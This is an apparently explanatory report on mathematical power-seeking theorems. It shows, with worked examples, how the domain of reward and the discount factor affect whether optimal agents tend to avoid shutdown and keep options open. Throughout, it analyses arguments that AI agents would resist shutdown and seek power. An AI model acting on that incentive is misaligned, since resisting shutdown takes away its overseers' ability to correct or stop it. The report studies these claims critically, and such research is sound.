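# How the domain of reward and the discount factor affect power-seeking theorems

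## What the power-seeking theorems claim

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that always take the best course of action for some goal. They identify environments in which, for most goals of a certain kind, the best course of action avoids shutdown and keeps many later options open. The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Researchers cite them in debates about whether advanced AI systems would resist human control.

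The informal argument that AI systems would seek power predates the theorems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Survival is the simplest example, since an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

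Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The 2021 version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists four papers with theorems of this sort. Most of them build on Turner and his co-authors' model, according to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

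### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues use MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows its current state. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, and the usual example is shutdown.

The fork example, as this report calls it, has five states: Start, Wait, Shutdown, A and B. From Start, the agent can move in one step to either Shutdown or Wait. From Wait, it can move in one step to either A or B. Shutdown, A and B are terminal, so each leads only back to itself.

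A reward function R attaches a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and this is the job of the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on earns the discounted return

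R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Suppose the rewards in the fork example are 0.2 at Start, 0.6 at Shutdown, 0.5 at Wait, 0.3 at A and 0.8 at B, and γ is 0.9. An agent in a terminal state collects the same reward at every step forever. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, its discounted total, counted from its arrival there, is ten times that reward. The three routes compare as follows.

| Route from Start | Calculation | Discounted return |
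| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 | 5.60 |
| Wait, then A | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.3 × 10 | 3.08 |
| Wait, then B | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.8 × 10 | 7.13 |

The optimal value of a state, V_R(s, γ), is the highest return that any policy can earn from it. Here the optimal value of Start is 7.13. An optimal policy is one that earns the optimal value from every state, so it waits and then goes to B.

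At γ = 1, the sum of rewards usually has no finite value, so Turner and colleagues consider the policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1. In that limit, whether a policy is optimal depends mainly on its long-run average reward per step. Rewards the agent collects before settling into its long-run behavior matter only when two policies have the same average.

### Formal power

Turner and colleagues start from a common view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent can do from that state under one reward function. Averaging this value over many reward functions should then measure how well the agent can do from that state in general.

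The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent can no longer do anything about, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition of formal power (which the papers write as POWER) removes both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R drawn from some probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, puts formal power on the same scale as the reward for a single step. A reward of r at every step from the next one onwards is worth γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives r.

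We can work out two cases in the fork example if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

- At Shutdown the agent has no choices left. Its optimal value minus its current reward is γ/(1 − γ) times R(Shutdown), so the formula leaves just R(Shutdown), which averages 1/2.
- At Wait the agent can settle in A or in B, and it will take whichever pays more. The formula leaves the larger of R(A) and R(B). The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

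Shutdown has a formal power of 1/2 and Wait has 2/3, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. A third lasting option for Wait would raise its power to 3/4, and in general n lasting options give n/(n + 1).

Whether an option lasts matters, because an option that the agent can enjoy only every other step is worth less than one it can keep. For example, Turner and colleagues compute the formal power of a state where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbour, from which it must move straight back. That power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

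These figures depend on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the only reward function considered pays 1 at Shutdown and 0 everywhere else, Shutdown has formal power 1 and Wait has 0. Claiming that shutdown "really" offers less power therefore requires a reason why that reward function should not settle the matter, which orbits are meant to provide.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

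The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states receive which values. In a world with two states, A and B, a reward function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to B has an orbit with two members, itself and the function that assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. If a reward function assigns 1 to both states, swapping them changes nothing, so its orbit has one member. With five states and five different values, the orbit has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit.

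When Turner and colleagues write that most reward functions favour one action over another, they are comparing counts within each orbit. They claim that in every orbit, there are at least as many reward functions for which the first action is optimal and the second is not as there are for which the reverse is true. Reward functions for which both actions are optimal, or neither is, are left out of both counts.

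In the fork example, an agent that cares only about average reward just passes through Start and Wait, so its best choice depends on which of Shutdown, A and B has the highest reward. Five different values can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Shutdown has the largest of the three rewards in 40 of them, and A or B has it in the other 80, so waiting is optimal twice as often as shutting down. If the reward function is instead 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere, the orbit has five members. Two make waiting optimal, one makes shutting down optimal, and two are ties because they put the reward on Start or Wait, where it cannot affect the long-run average. The power-seeking tendency is this pattern repeated across every orbit. Its strength is the fraction of an orbit's members that favour the choice that keeps more options open, which is two thirds in the orbit of 120.

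The definition is weaker than the everyday word "most" in one respect. Since m need only be at least n, an even split satisfies the definition, and so does an orbit made up entirely of ties. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove that the reverse claim fails where one side offers strictly more, in a sense they make precise. This guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in every orbit. The comparisons are also pairwise. Most reward functions might rank a first state below a second, and most might rank the second below a third, without most of them agreeing on the whole ordering, because different reward functions can make up each majority.

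In another respect, the definition is stronger than a statement about random rewards. Early versions of the theorems assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the calculation of 1/2 and 2/3 above. The orbit version drops that assumption. For any starting reward function, however lopsided, the count over its permutations gives the same result or a stronger one. Turner and colleagues also apply the definition to probability distributions over reward functions, permuting the distribution instead of a single function. A distribution that treats every state independently and identically is unchanged by any permutation, so its orbit has one member and a claim about "most" of the orbit becomes a single inequality.

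Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates the definition and adds the condition that the class of distributions must be closed under permutation, so that reshuffling a member always produces another member. This condition makes a limit of the theorems easier to see. The class of reward functions that rank Shutdown above everything else is not closed, because reshuffling one can produce a reward function that ranks something else first. The theorems therefore don't establish how many reward functions within that class favor power-seeking.

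This count doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Forty of the 120 members in the example make shutdown the best choice, and a designer could pick one of those forty every time without contradicting the mathematics. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to occur in practice, and Thorstad disputes that results like these show what real agents will pursue.

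### More power does not always mean more often optimal

Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking, relative to another action, if it leads to a state with more formal power. When the outcome is random, they compare the expected formal power of the next state. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the action is optimal for most reward functions or, given a probability distribution over reward functions, that it has the higher optimality probability. An action's optimality probability is the chance that some optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward function takes it.

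Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that the second claim does not follow from the first by definition. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between going north and going north-east, with γ = 1 and rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The state to the north has more formal power (3/4, compared with 2/3 for the state to the north-east), but going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

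The following environment has exactly these numbers. Call the two neighbouring states N and E. At N, the agent can stay forever or move to E. From E, it must move to A or B, where it then remains. The agent can therefore end up in three states from N (N, A or B) but only two from E (A or B), which gives the 3/4 and the 2/3. Going north is optimal only if N has a higher reward than both A and B, which happens a third of the time. In the other two thirds of cases, the agent does better by going straight to E, because going through N would replace a step at the better of A and B with a step at N, where the reward is lower.

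That single step would not matter to an agent that considered only long-run average reward, since it can reach A or B by either route. It matters here because the policies at γ = 1 are the limit of optimal policies for γ just below 1, where a delay still lowers the discounted return.

Turner gave a simpler example in an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Someone can teleport to every place on Earth but one, and can first spend a moment on an upgrade that adds the missing place. The upgrade increases what they can do, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to skip it and go. Formal power is an average, so an extra option raises it by helping a great deal in a few cases, whereas optimality probability counts only the cases in which an action is best.

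Formal power and the probability of being optimal can also differ when the comparison covers most reward distributions instead of one. N offers everything that E offers and one thing more, so N has at least as much formal power as E for most distributions. But going north is not at least as likely to be optimal as going east for most distributions. That claim would have to hold for independent, evenly spread rewards, because that distribution is the only one in its orbit, and under it going north is half as likely to be optimal as going east.

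### The theorems and the two choices behind them

The theorems therefore state conditions under which most reward functions favour the option that leaves more possibilities open. One result covers every discount factor from 0 to 1. It requires the futures open after one action to include an exact, step-for-step copy of the futures open after the other, once the states have been relabelled. It also restricts how the agent can reach those states. Few environments contain such a copy. Even the fork example does not, because Shutdown begins to yield reward at the first step, while A and B begin to do so only at the second.

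The other main result concerns agents that maximise average reward. Its conditions are much weaker, because only the lasting outcomes need to match. If two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for most reward functions it is optimal to head for the larger set. The result applies to the fork example, since swapping the labels of Shutdown and A turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. It does not apply to the environment with N and E, because the outcomes that lie beyond E also lie beyond N. From this result Turner and colleagues derive their best-known conclusion, that agents which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown wherever shutdown is a terminal state and several other lasting outcomes can be reached. The proofs of both results match each reward function that favours the smaller set with a permuted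 one that favours the larger.

Both results assume that R assigns reward to states. R could instead assign reward to observation histories, which are the complete sequences of what the agent observes in an episode, or to action histories, which also record what the agent did. The permutations would then shuffle histories instead of states, so an orbit would have different members and the count within it could differ.

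The discount factor can also change which action is optimal. With the five rewards from the table, waiting earns 7.13 and shutting down earns 5.60 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.1, waiting earns about 0.259 and shutting down about 0.267, so the optimal policy shuts down, even though Wait still has the greater formal power.

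## Rewards over states and over whole observation histories

The results for state-based reward rest on a counting argument, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a small example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end up at either a cherry or an apple. Death, the cherry and the apple are all terminal states, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses whichever has the highest reward.

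### Swapping rewards in Pac-Man

If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, going left is optimal. Swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes going right optimal. Only one other member of the orbit makes death the best outcome, and the same two swaps turn it into the remaining two members.

| Reward function | Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
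| First original | 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| Death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |
| Second original | 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| Death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| Death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |

The argument works for any values. If a reward function makes death strictly better than both fruits, swapping death's value with either fruit's gives that fruit the highest value, so surviving becomes strictly better. Each swap turns different reward functions into different variants, because repeating it restores the original. The two swaps also never produce the same variant, because they put the highest value on different fruits. So for every member of an orbit that makes dying strictly better, at least two make surviving strictly better.

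The ratio can be higher when there are ties. With the values 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Death ties with one of the fruits in two of them and comes last in the third, so surviving is strictly better in one member and dying is strictly better in none.

The same argument applies to the cherry and the apple, each of which is also the best outcome in only two of the six rows. Death differs because the agent has to decide about it immediately. It must go right immediately to avoid death, but it doesn't yet have to do anything to avoid the cherry. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. A robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay in that exact spot forever, but it may well pass through. An agent that enters a terminal state can't leave, so if it tends not to stay in that state forever, it also tends not to enter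 it.

In the 2021 essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner argues that such a count carries over from one situation to the next. If 99.99% of an orbit's members make survival strictly optimal, then the death states are inferior for all of those members, and an optimal agent will try to avoid them wherever it finds itself. But the count carries over only to situations where the agent can still reach a lasting outcome that is better than death. In the second row of the table, death is worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0. An agent with that reward function goes right at the start, but if something forced it into a corridor that led only to the apple or to a ghost, it would do better to choose the ghost.

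### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Options often involve more than one state. An agent might alternate between two states forever, or take an action with a random result. Turner and colleagues therefore describe each lasting option by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Staying at the cherry has a share of 1 at the cherry and 0 elsewhere, and alternating between two states has a share of 1/2 at each. The average reward of an option is the sum over all states of each state's share times its reward.

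A larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller set if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Swapping the rewards within each pair then swaps the values of the smaller set and its copy. So if the smaller set had the best option before the swap, the larger set has the best option afterwards. This extends the Pac-Man argument from single outcomes to sets of options.

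Turner and colleagues expect copies to be common in the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use, because those environments tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move between three similar rooms, everything it can do in one room has a counterpart in each of the others. The similarity of the rooms is therefore enough for the argument, even if nobody can list everything the robot might do in them.

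The exchange must also leave the agent's other options unchanged. Suppose an agent can press one of three buttons. The first leads to X, the second leads to Y, and the third leads to Y nine times in ten and to Z otherwise. The first two options are copies of each other, since exchanging X and Y turns one into the other, but this exchange also changes the third option. If X, Y and Z have the values 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders, the first button is best three times, the second twice and the third once. Without the third button, the first two would each be best three times. The third button beats the second when Y is worth 5 and Z is worth 10, because it then averages 5.5. Turner and colleagues exclude such cases in their average-reward theorem by requiring that the options outside the two sets involve none of the same states.

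If no copy exists, the counting argument gives no result. This can happen when survival leads to chance outcomes the agent can't control. Suppose shutting down leads to S for certain, and surviving leads to A or B on the toss of a fair coin. Swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into a coin toss. If one of the three states is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, surviving is better in two of the three variants. If two of the states are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, shutting down is better in two of the three. Which choice is better in the majority of variants depends on the orbit, so neither is better for most reward functions in the theorems' sense.

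Even when the surviving agent has a second gamble to choose from, shutting down can be strictly better for more members of an orbit than surviving is. Suppose each gamble has three equally likely outcomes and the six outcomes are all different, so that there are seven states including S. If five states are worth 1 and two are worth 0, the orbit has 21 members. Shutting down is strictly better for nine of them, surviving is strictly better for six, and the other six are ties.

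Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. In the 2021 essay, Turner sketches a reason to expect the result to weaken gradually. If rewards are uniformly distributed, a slight change to what the agent can do should only slightly change the probability that an option is optimal, so an environment that almost has the right symmetry should almost obey the theorem. This is plausible for small departures from symmetry, but replacing a sure outcome with a coin toss is a large departure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches the related conclusion, in a more abstract, decision-theoretic framework, that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

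### From at least half to n/(n + 1)

Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, it does at least as well for at least half of every orbit. This bound is weaker than it could be, since in Pac-Man it gives one half while the table shows two thirds. They conjectured that a bigger difference in options would produce a bigger majority, so that if going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, right would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

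Turner and Tadepalli proved this in 2022. Suppose the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, and that exchanging the smaller set with any one copy leaves the other copies unchanged. Each variant that favours the smaller set then yields n different variants that favour the larger set, so at least n times as many variants favour the larger set. The smaller set is therefore favoured in at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit, and the larger set does at least as well in at least n/(n + 1) of it.

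They apply this to a toy MDP from the 2021 paper, in which an agent can go left, right or up. Going up leads to a terminal state. The other two directions lead to three more states where the agent can stay forever, one on the left and two on the right. The old theorem showed that avoiding the terminal state was optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the new one raises this to at least three-quarters. The true share can be higher, because the agent can also alternate between two neighbouring states on the left, one of which it can't stay in. For example, if the reward is 1 at a single state and 0 everywhere else, avoiding the terminal state is strictly better for four positions of the 1, and entering it is strictly better for only one.

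The full game of Pac-Man has many more lasting outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest, without calculating the figure, that perhaps only one in a million state-based reward functions would make dying immediately optimal. The theorem would give roughly that bound if surviving led to about a million separate copies of the outcomes that dying leads to.

The bound depends on the ratio between the sizes of the two sets, so one option against ten gives the same bound as two against twenty. When the larger number isn't a multiple of the smaller, the remainder doesn't count toward the bound. In an example from Turner's essay, dying offers two terminal states and living offers 51. Only 25 separate pairs fit into 51, so the bound is 25/26, or 96.15%. If all the rewards are different, the highest is equally likely to be on any of the 53 states, which gives 51/53, or 96.23%. Turner and Tadepalli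 conjecture a general version of this improvement, for options that needn't be single states.

The formal power of a state with n lasting options is also n/(n + 1) when each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two values agree because the chance that another reward drawn this way falls below a given level equals that level.

### The screen example

So far, the argument has swapped values between states. It applies equally to anything an agent can choose between, including complete observation histories. It doesn't require an MDP, as long as the agent picks from finitely many options and maximises expected utility. Here a utility function assigns a single number to a whole outcome, whereas a reward function assigns one at each step.

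The screen example has three steps. At step one, the agent either disconnects itself or stays connected, and the screen is blank whichever it does. At steps two and three, it presses 0 or 1. If it is connected, the screen shows the digit it pressed. If it has disconnected itself, the screen reads "off" both times, whatever it presses. (An action history would record those useless presses, but an observation history doesn't.)

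First suppose that utility depends only on the final screen, which gives this example the same structure as Pac-Man. A disconnected agent can end only on "off", while a connected one can end on 0 or 1. If the utilities of the three screens are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying connected is best with probability 2/3.

If utility depends on the whole observation history, a disconnected agent can get only "off, off" (omitting the blank screen, which is the same in every case), while a connected agent can get 00, 01, 10 or 11. Four of these five histories require the agent to stay connected, so the probability that staying connected is best rises to 4/5.

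As in the fork example, these probabilities are also shares of an orbit. If the five utilities are all different, staying connected is best under 96 of the 120 variants.

Both versions have the same buttons and screen, and differ only in whether the utility function can distinguish the histories 01 and 11, which end on the same digit. Each extra step doubles the number of histories available to a connected agent without adding any final screens. With T steps in total, a connected agent has 2ᵀ⁻¹ available histories and a disconnected agent has one.

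| Steps in the episode | Staying connected is best, by final screen | Staying connected is best, by observation history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 16/17 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 512/513 |
| 50 | 2/3 | all but about 1 in 563 trillion |

A screen that can show more symbols strengthens the tendency in both versions. If the screen can show any of ten digits, the final-screen figure is 10/11 for an episode of any length, and the history figure is 100/101 with only three steps.

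The copy condition is also easier to satisfy with histories. In a deterministic environment, each way of acting produces exactly one observation history, and the utilities of any two histories can be swapped, so a larger set of histories always contains a copy of a smaller one. In the fork example, timing prevents a match when γ is below 1, but it can't do so here because each history gets a single utility as a whole. If the observations are random, the condition can fail just as it does for states, because swapping histories can't turn a history that occurs for certain into a probability distribution over several.

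### Pixel-flipping

Turner's pixel-flipping environments show how large these numbers can get. An agent looks at a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning none of its later choices affect what it sees.

An agent that dies this way has one possible observation history. An agent that flips the second pixel instead still has 49 effective choices, each among 10,000 pixels, which gives 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories. These histories are all different because comparing consecutive images shows which pixel the agent flipped. So for every utility function over observation histories, staying alive is at least as good as dying under at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of its variants.

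The agent doesn't have to die for the argument to apply. Suppose the first action merely restricts it to flipping one of two pixels for the rest of the episode. It then has 2⁴⁹ possible histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The histories of an unrestricted agent contain about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set, so the same argument favours keeping full control by that ratio. (Turner's figure is 10¹⁸², which is slightly too high because it rounds 5.6 × 10¹⁴ down to 10¹⁴.)

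A smaller image allows a direct comparison between histories and states. With 2 × 2 pixels and 50 steps, a living agent has 4⁴⁹ (about 3.2 × 10²⁹) possible observation histories, while a dead agent has one. Turner then models the same environment as an MDP in which each state records the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. The agent remains in its final state forever, so only that state's reward affects its average reward. Turner counts one final state for a dead agent and 16 for a living one, since there are 16 ways to colour four pixels, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants favour survival.

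The correct number of final states for a living agent is 8. Every step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, and only half of the 16 images can appear at the last step. This correction lowers the fraction to 8/9 but barely affects the comparison. About one variant in nine makes dying best under state-based reward, while at most one in 3.2 × 10²⁹ makes it strictly better under arbitrary utility over observation histories.

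### Why adding up rewards weakens the tendency

Ordinary reinforcement learning also evaluates whole sequences, but it gives very different numbers because the discounted return restricts how those sequences can be valued. An arbitrary utility function can assign a separate value to every history, whereas under the discounted return each observation has a single reward, and these rewards, together with γ, determine the value of every history.

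We can see what this rules out in the screen example. Write r₀, r₁ and r_off for the rewards of the three readings, and ignore the blank first screen. Up to a common factor, the five histories have these values:

- 00 is worth r₀ + γr₀.
- 01 is worth r₀ + γr₁.
- 10 is worth r₁ + γr₀.
- 11 is worth r₁ + γr₁.
- "Off, off" is worth r_off + γr_off.

If r₀ is larger than r₁, no other connected history is worth more than 00, and if r₁ is larger, none is worth more than 11. With this kind of reward, then, only two of the four connected histories, 00 and 11, can ever be the single best. The agent should stay connected whenever the better digit has a higher reward than "off", which happens with probability 2/3, the same as when only the final screen mattered. Adding more steps doesn't change this, since the best connected history just repeats the better digit.

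Part of the effect returns if reward can also depend on the step number, so that a 0 at step two and a 0 at step three can have different values. Any of the four histories can then be the single best. Suppose all six rewards, for three readings at each of two steps, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. At each step, a connected agent gets the larger of two random rewards, while a disconnected agent gets one random reward. Staying connected is best with probability 11/15, or about 73%, which is between the 67% for reward that ignores the step and the 80% for arbitrary utility over histories. The values of the four histories are still not independent, because a high reward for 0 at step two raises the value of both 00 and 01.

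In Turner's MDP, the states already include the step number, but the agent stays in its final state forever. The 49 images before the last one therefore don't affect the long-run average reward, so all histories that end on the same image have the same average. This reduces about 3.2 × 10²⁹ histories to eight outcomes.

Turner infers that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over everything it might observe, could be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner would be with a random state-based reward function. The counts support this if "random" means that every history gets its own independent number. For the 2 × 2 image, that would take more than 10²⁹ numbers. Any utility function that a person could write down has to follow some pattern, which restricts the possible variants, just as the discounted return does. Turner's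 2021 essay raises the same issue for reward functions built from a few chosen features of a state. Most permutations of such a function may still favour seeking power, but they may not be expressible with those features.

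## Utility over action histories

In the screen example, a disconnected agent's presses never affect the screen, but its action history still records them. A utility function over action histories can therefore value one press above another, which gives the agent more outcomes to choose from.

People often confuse two claims about utility functions of this kind. Rationalisation is the claim that, for any policy, some utility function makes that policy optimal. Balance is the claim that no first action is best for more members of an orbit than any other first action. Rationalisation needs only one suitable utility function per policy, while balance depends on how many utility functions favour each action. Both claims are true in the screen example, but in some environments only one is.

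### A utility function for any policy

Any deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action after the same history, is optimal for some utility function over action histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy yields utility 1, the maximum. For example, if the policy is to disconnect, then press 1, then press 0, an agent with this utility function disconnects itself because only that exact sequence has utility 1.

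The construction also works with a reward at each step. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) gives the agent a reward of 1 at each step if it does what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy forever gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the maximum because no reward exceeds 1. A wrong action after t steps lowers the return by γᵗ, and later rewards can't make up the loss.

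This is true for every discount factor, so a myopic agent and a far-sighted one behave identically under this reward. At γ = 0 only the current step counts, and the prescribed action still earns a reward of 1, while any other action earns 0. At γ = 1 a single lapse has no effect on the long-run average reward, but it still rules a policy out because it lowers the discounted return at every γ just below 1.

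A reward for obeying a policy can fail to justify that policy if episodes can end early. Suppose shutdown stops all further reward, and the policy is to shut down immediately. Obeying gives a reward of 1 and then nothing. Disobeying once and always obeying afterwards gives γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. For any γ above 1/2, the reward meant to justify shutting down would instead justify staying on.

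Two other versions avoid this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) rewards the agent every few steps, but only if its whole history so far belongs to a chosen set, so one wrong action loses all later reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) sets the reward to 0 for actions the policy takes and −1 for all others, so shutting down earns 0 and any disobedience earns less. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. Because these policies depend only on the current state, the reward can be defined on states and actions without any record of the past.

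Leike and colleagues use their version of the construction optimistically. They choose the set of histories in which the agent avoids a list of safety problems, such as an incentive to prevent people from switching it off. If the agent can keep to that set, some reward function makes it do so. They add that a learned reward model might be unable to represent that function, or might need too much data to learn it. Shah uses nearly the same construction to argue that calling something a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour. Both uses are legitimate because the construction works equally well for good and bad policies. It also requires knowing the desired behaviour in advance.

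Unlike a deterministic policy, a policy that randomises can be optimal only if it ties with other policies. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between pressing 0 and pressing 1. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of the two presses, which can't exceed the larger of them. So if tossing the coin is optimal, then pressing 0, pressing 1 and any other mixture of the two are also optimal. The reward of 0 and −1 creates such ties because it assigns 0 to every action that the policy sometimes takes. A robot that twitches at random is therefore never the unique maximiser of a utility function over histories, but a robot that carries out one fixed, random-looking sequence of twitches can be.

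### Behaviour that state-based reward never makes strictly best

If ties count, even state-based reward can rationalise any policy, because a constant reward function makes every policy optimal. The domains differ in which behaviour they can make strictly best.

Turner and colleagues give an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. No state-based reward function makes it uniquely optimal to alternate between them. If one state gives more reward, the agent does better to settle there, and if both give the same reward, all policies are equally good. The table shows the discounted returns for an agent that starts at X, with γ = 0.9. In the last column, reward depends on the action instead of the state.

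| Behaviour | X pays 1, Y pays 0.8 | X pays 0.8, Y pays 1 | Moving pays 1, staying pays 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at X | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Move to Y and stay there | 8.2 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Alternate | 9.05 | 8.95 | 10 |

Alternating ranks first by a wide margin when reward can depend on the action, but only second in both state-based columns, so Turner and colleagues leave such behaviours out of their counts. Similarly, the histories 01 and 10 in the screen example cannot rank strictly first when each reading has a fixed reward.

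Rewards over states and actions can rank any deterministic policy first, but they can't produce every ranking of the policies below it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes an environment with two states, in which the agent chooses its next state at every step. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to the first state, always go to the second, stay put, and switch every time. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

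We can see why by adding up how often each policy uses each state-action pair. The values of the two "always go" policies sum to 1.5 times the value of staying put plus 0.5 times the value of switching. The two "always go" policies therefore can't both rank above staying put and switching, or both rank below them. A utility function that values each complete history separately doesn't have to satisfy that equation, and in this environment it can produce all 24 rankings. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that, in some environments, there are tasks that no reward function without memory of the past can capture. It also gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether such a reward function exists for a given task.

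### Why neither first action is favoured

The proof of balance swaps utilities, as the Pac-Man argument did. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent has k actions at every step, regardless of its earlier actions. Each action history is then a sequence of T actions, and kᵀ⁻¹ histories begin with each possible first action.

For any two first actions a and b, each history that begins with a can be paired with the history that begins with b and continues in the same way. Swapping the two utilities within every pair produces another member of the same orbit. If the best history that began with a was better than the best one that began with b, the reverse is true after the swap. As in Pac-Man, the swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so every orbit contains as many variants in which a is strictly better as variants in which b is strictly better.

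In the screen example, a disconnected agent has four action histories, because it can still press 00, 01, 10 or 11 even though this has no effect on the screen. A connected agent also has four. If all eight utilities are different, the orbit has 40,320 members, and staying connected is best in half of them (20,160).

| What utility depends on | Outcomes if disconnected | Outcomes if connected | Share of variants in which staying connected is best |
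| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Action history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

More steps raise the observation-history figure towards 1 but leave the action-history figure at 1/2. Switching to action histories makes a larger difference in the pixel-flipping environment with 10,000 pixels. There, the fatal first flip leaves only one observation history but 10¹⁹⁶ action histories, as many as any other first flip, because action histories also count a dead agent's ineffective flips.

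Balance compares one action with one other action, so it does not imply that half of all utility functions favour dying. The pixel-flipping agent has 10,000 possible first actions, and only one is fatal. If the utilities are all different, the best history begins with the fatal flip in one variant out of 10,000. An agent with a random utility function over action histories will therefore usually survive the first step, but it is equally likely to avoid flipping any other particular pixel.

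### Rationalisation without balance

Utility over action histories can justify any behaviour, but that doesn't rule out a tendency to favour power-seeking. The observation histories in the screen example suggest why. Each of the five can be the single best, including "off, off", so some variants of the utility function favour disconnecting, but staying connected is best in four-fifths of them.

State-action reward gives a cleaner counterexample, because it allows every deterministic policy to be uniquely optimal. Suppose each terminal state has m buttons that affect only the reward, and pressing a given button in a given state always gives the same reward. An agent that maximises average reward will go to the reachable terminal state that has the highest-reward button and press that button forever. Shutdown has m state-button pairs, and the n other terminal states have nm. If all the rewards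 are different, avoiding shutdown is best in nm/(m + nm) = n/(n + 1) of the variants, the same fraction as without the buttons.

In the fork example with two buttons in each terminal state, shutdown has two state-button combinations and A and B have four between them, so waiting is best in 2/3 of the variants. If each whole action history had its own utility instead, shutting down and waiting would be balanced, because the agent has two actions at every step either way. An agent that shut down chooses between two useless buttons while an agent that waited chooses between A and B, and both choices count equally. Under state-action reward, the useless choice adds much less, because pressing the same button has the same value at step two and step fifty.

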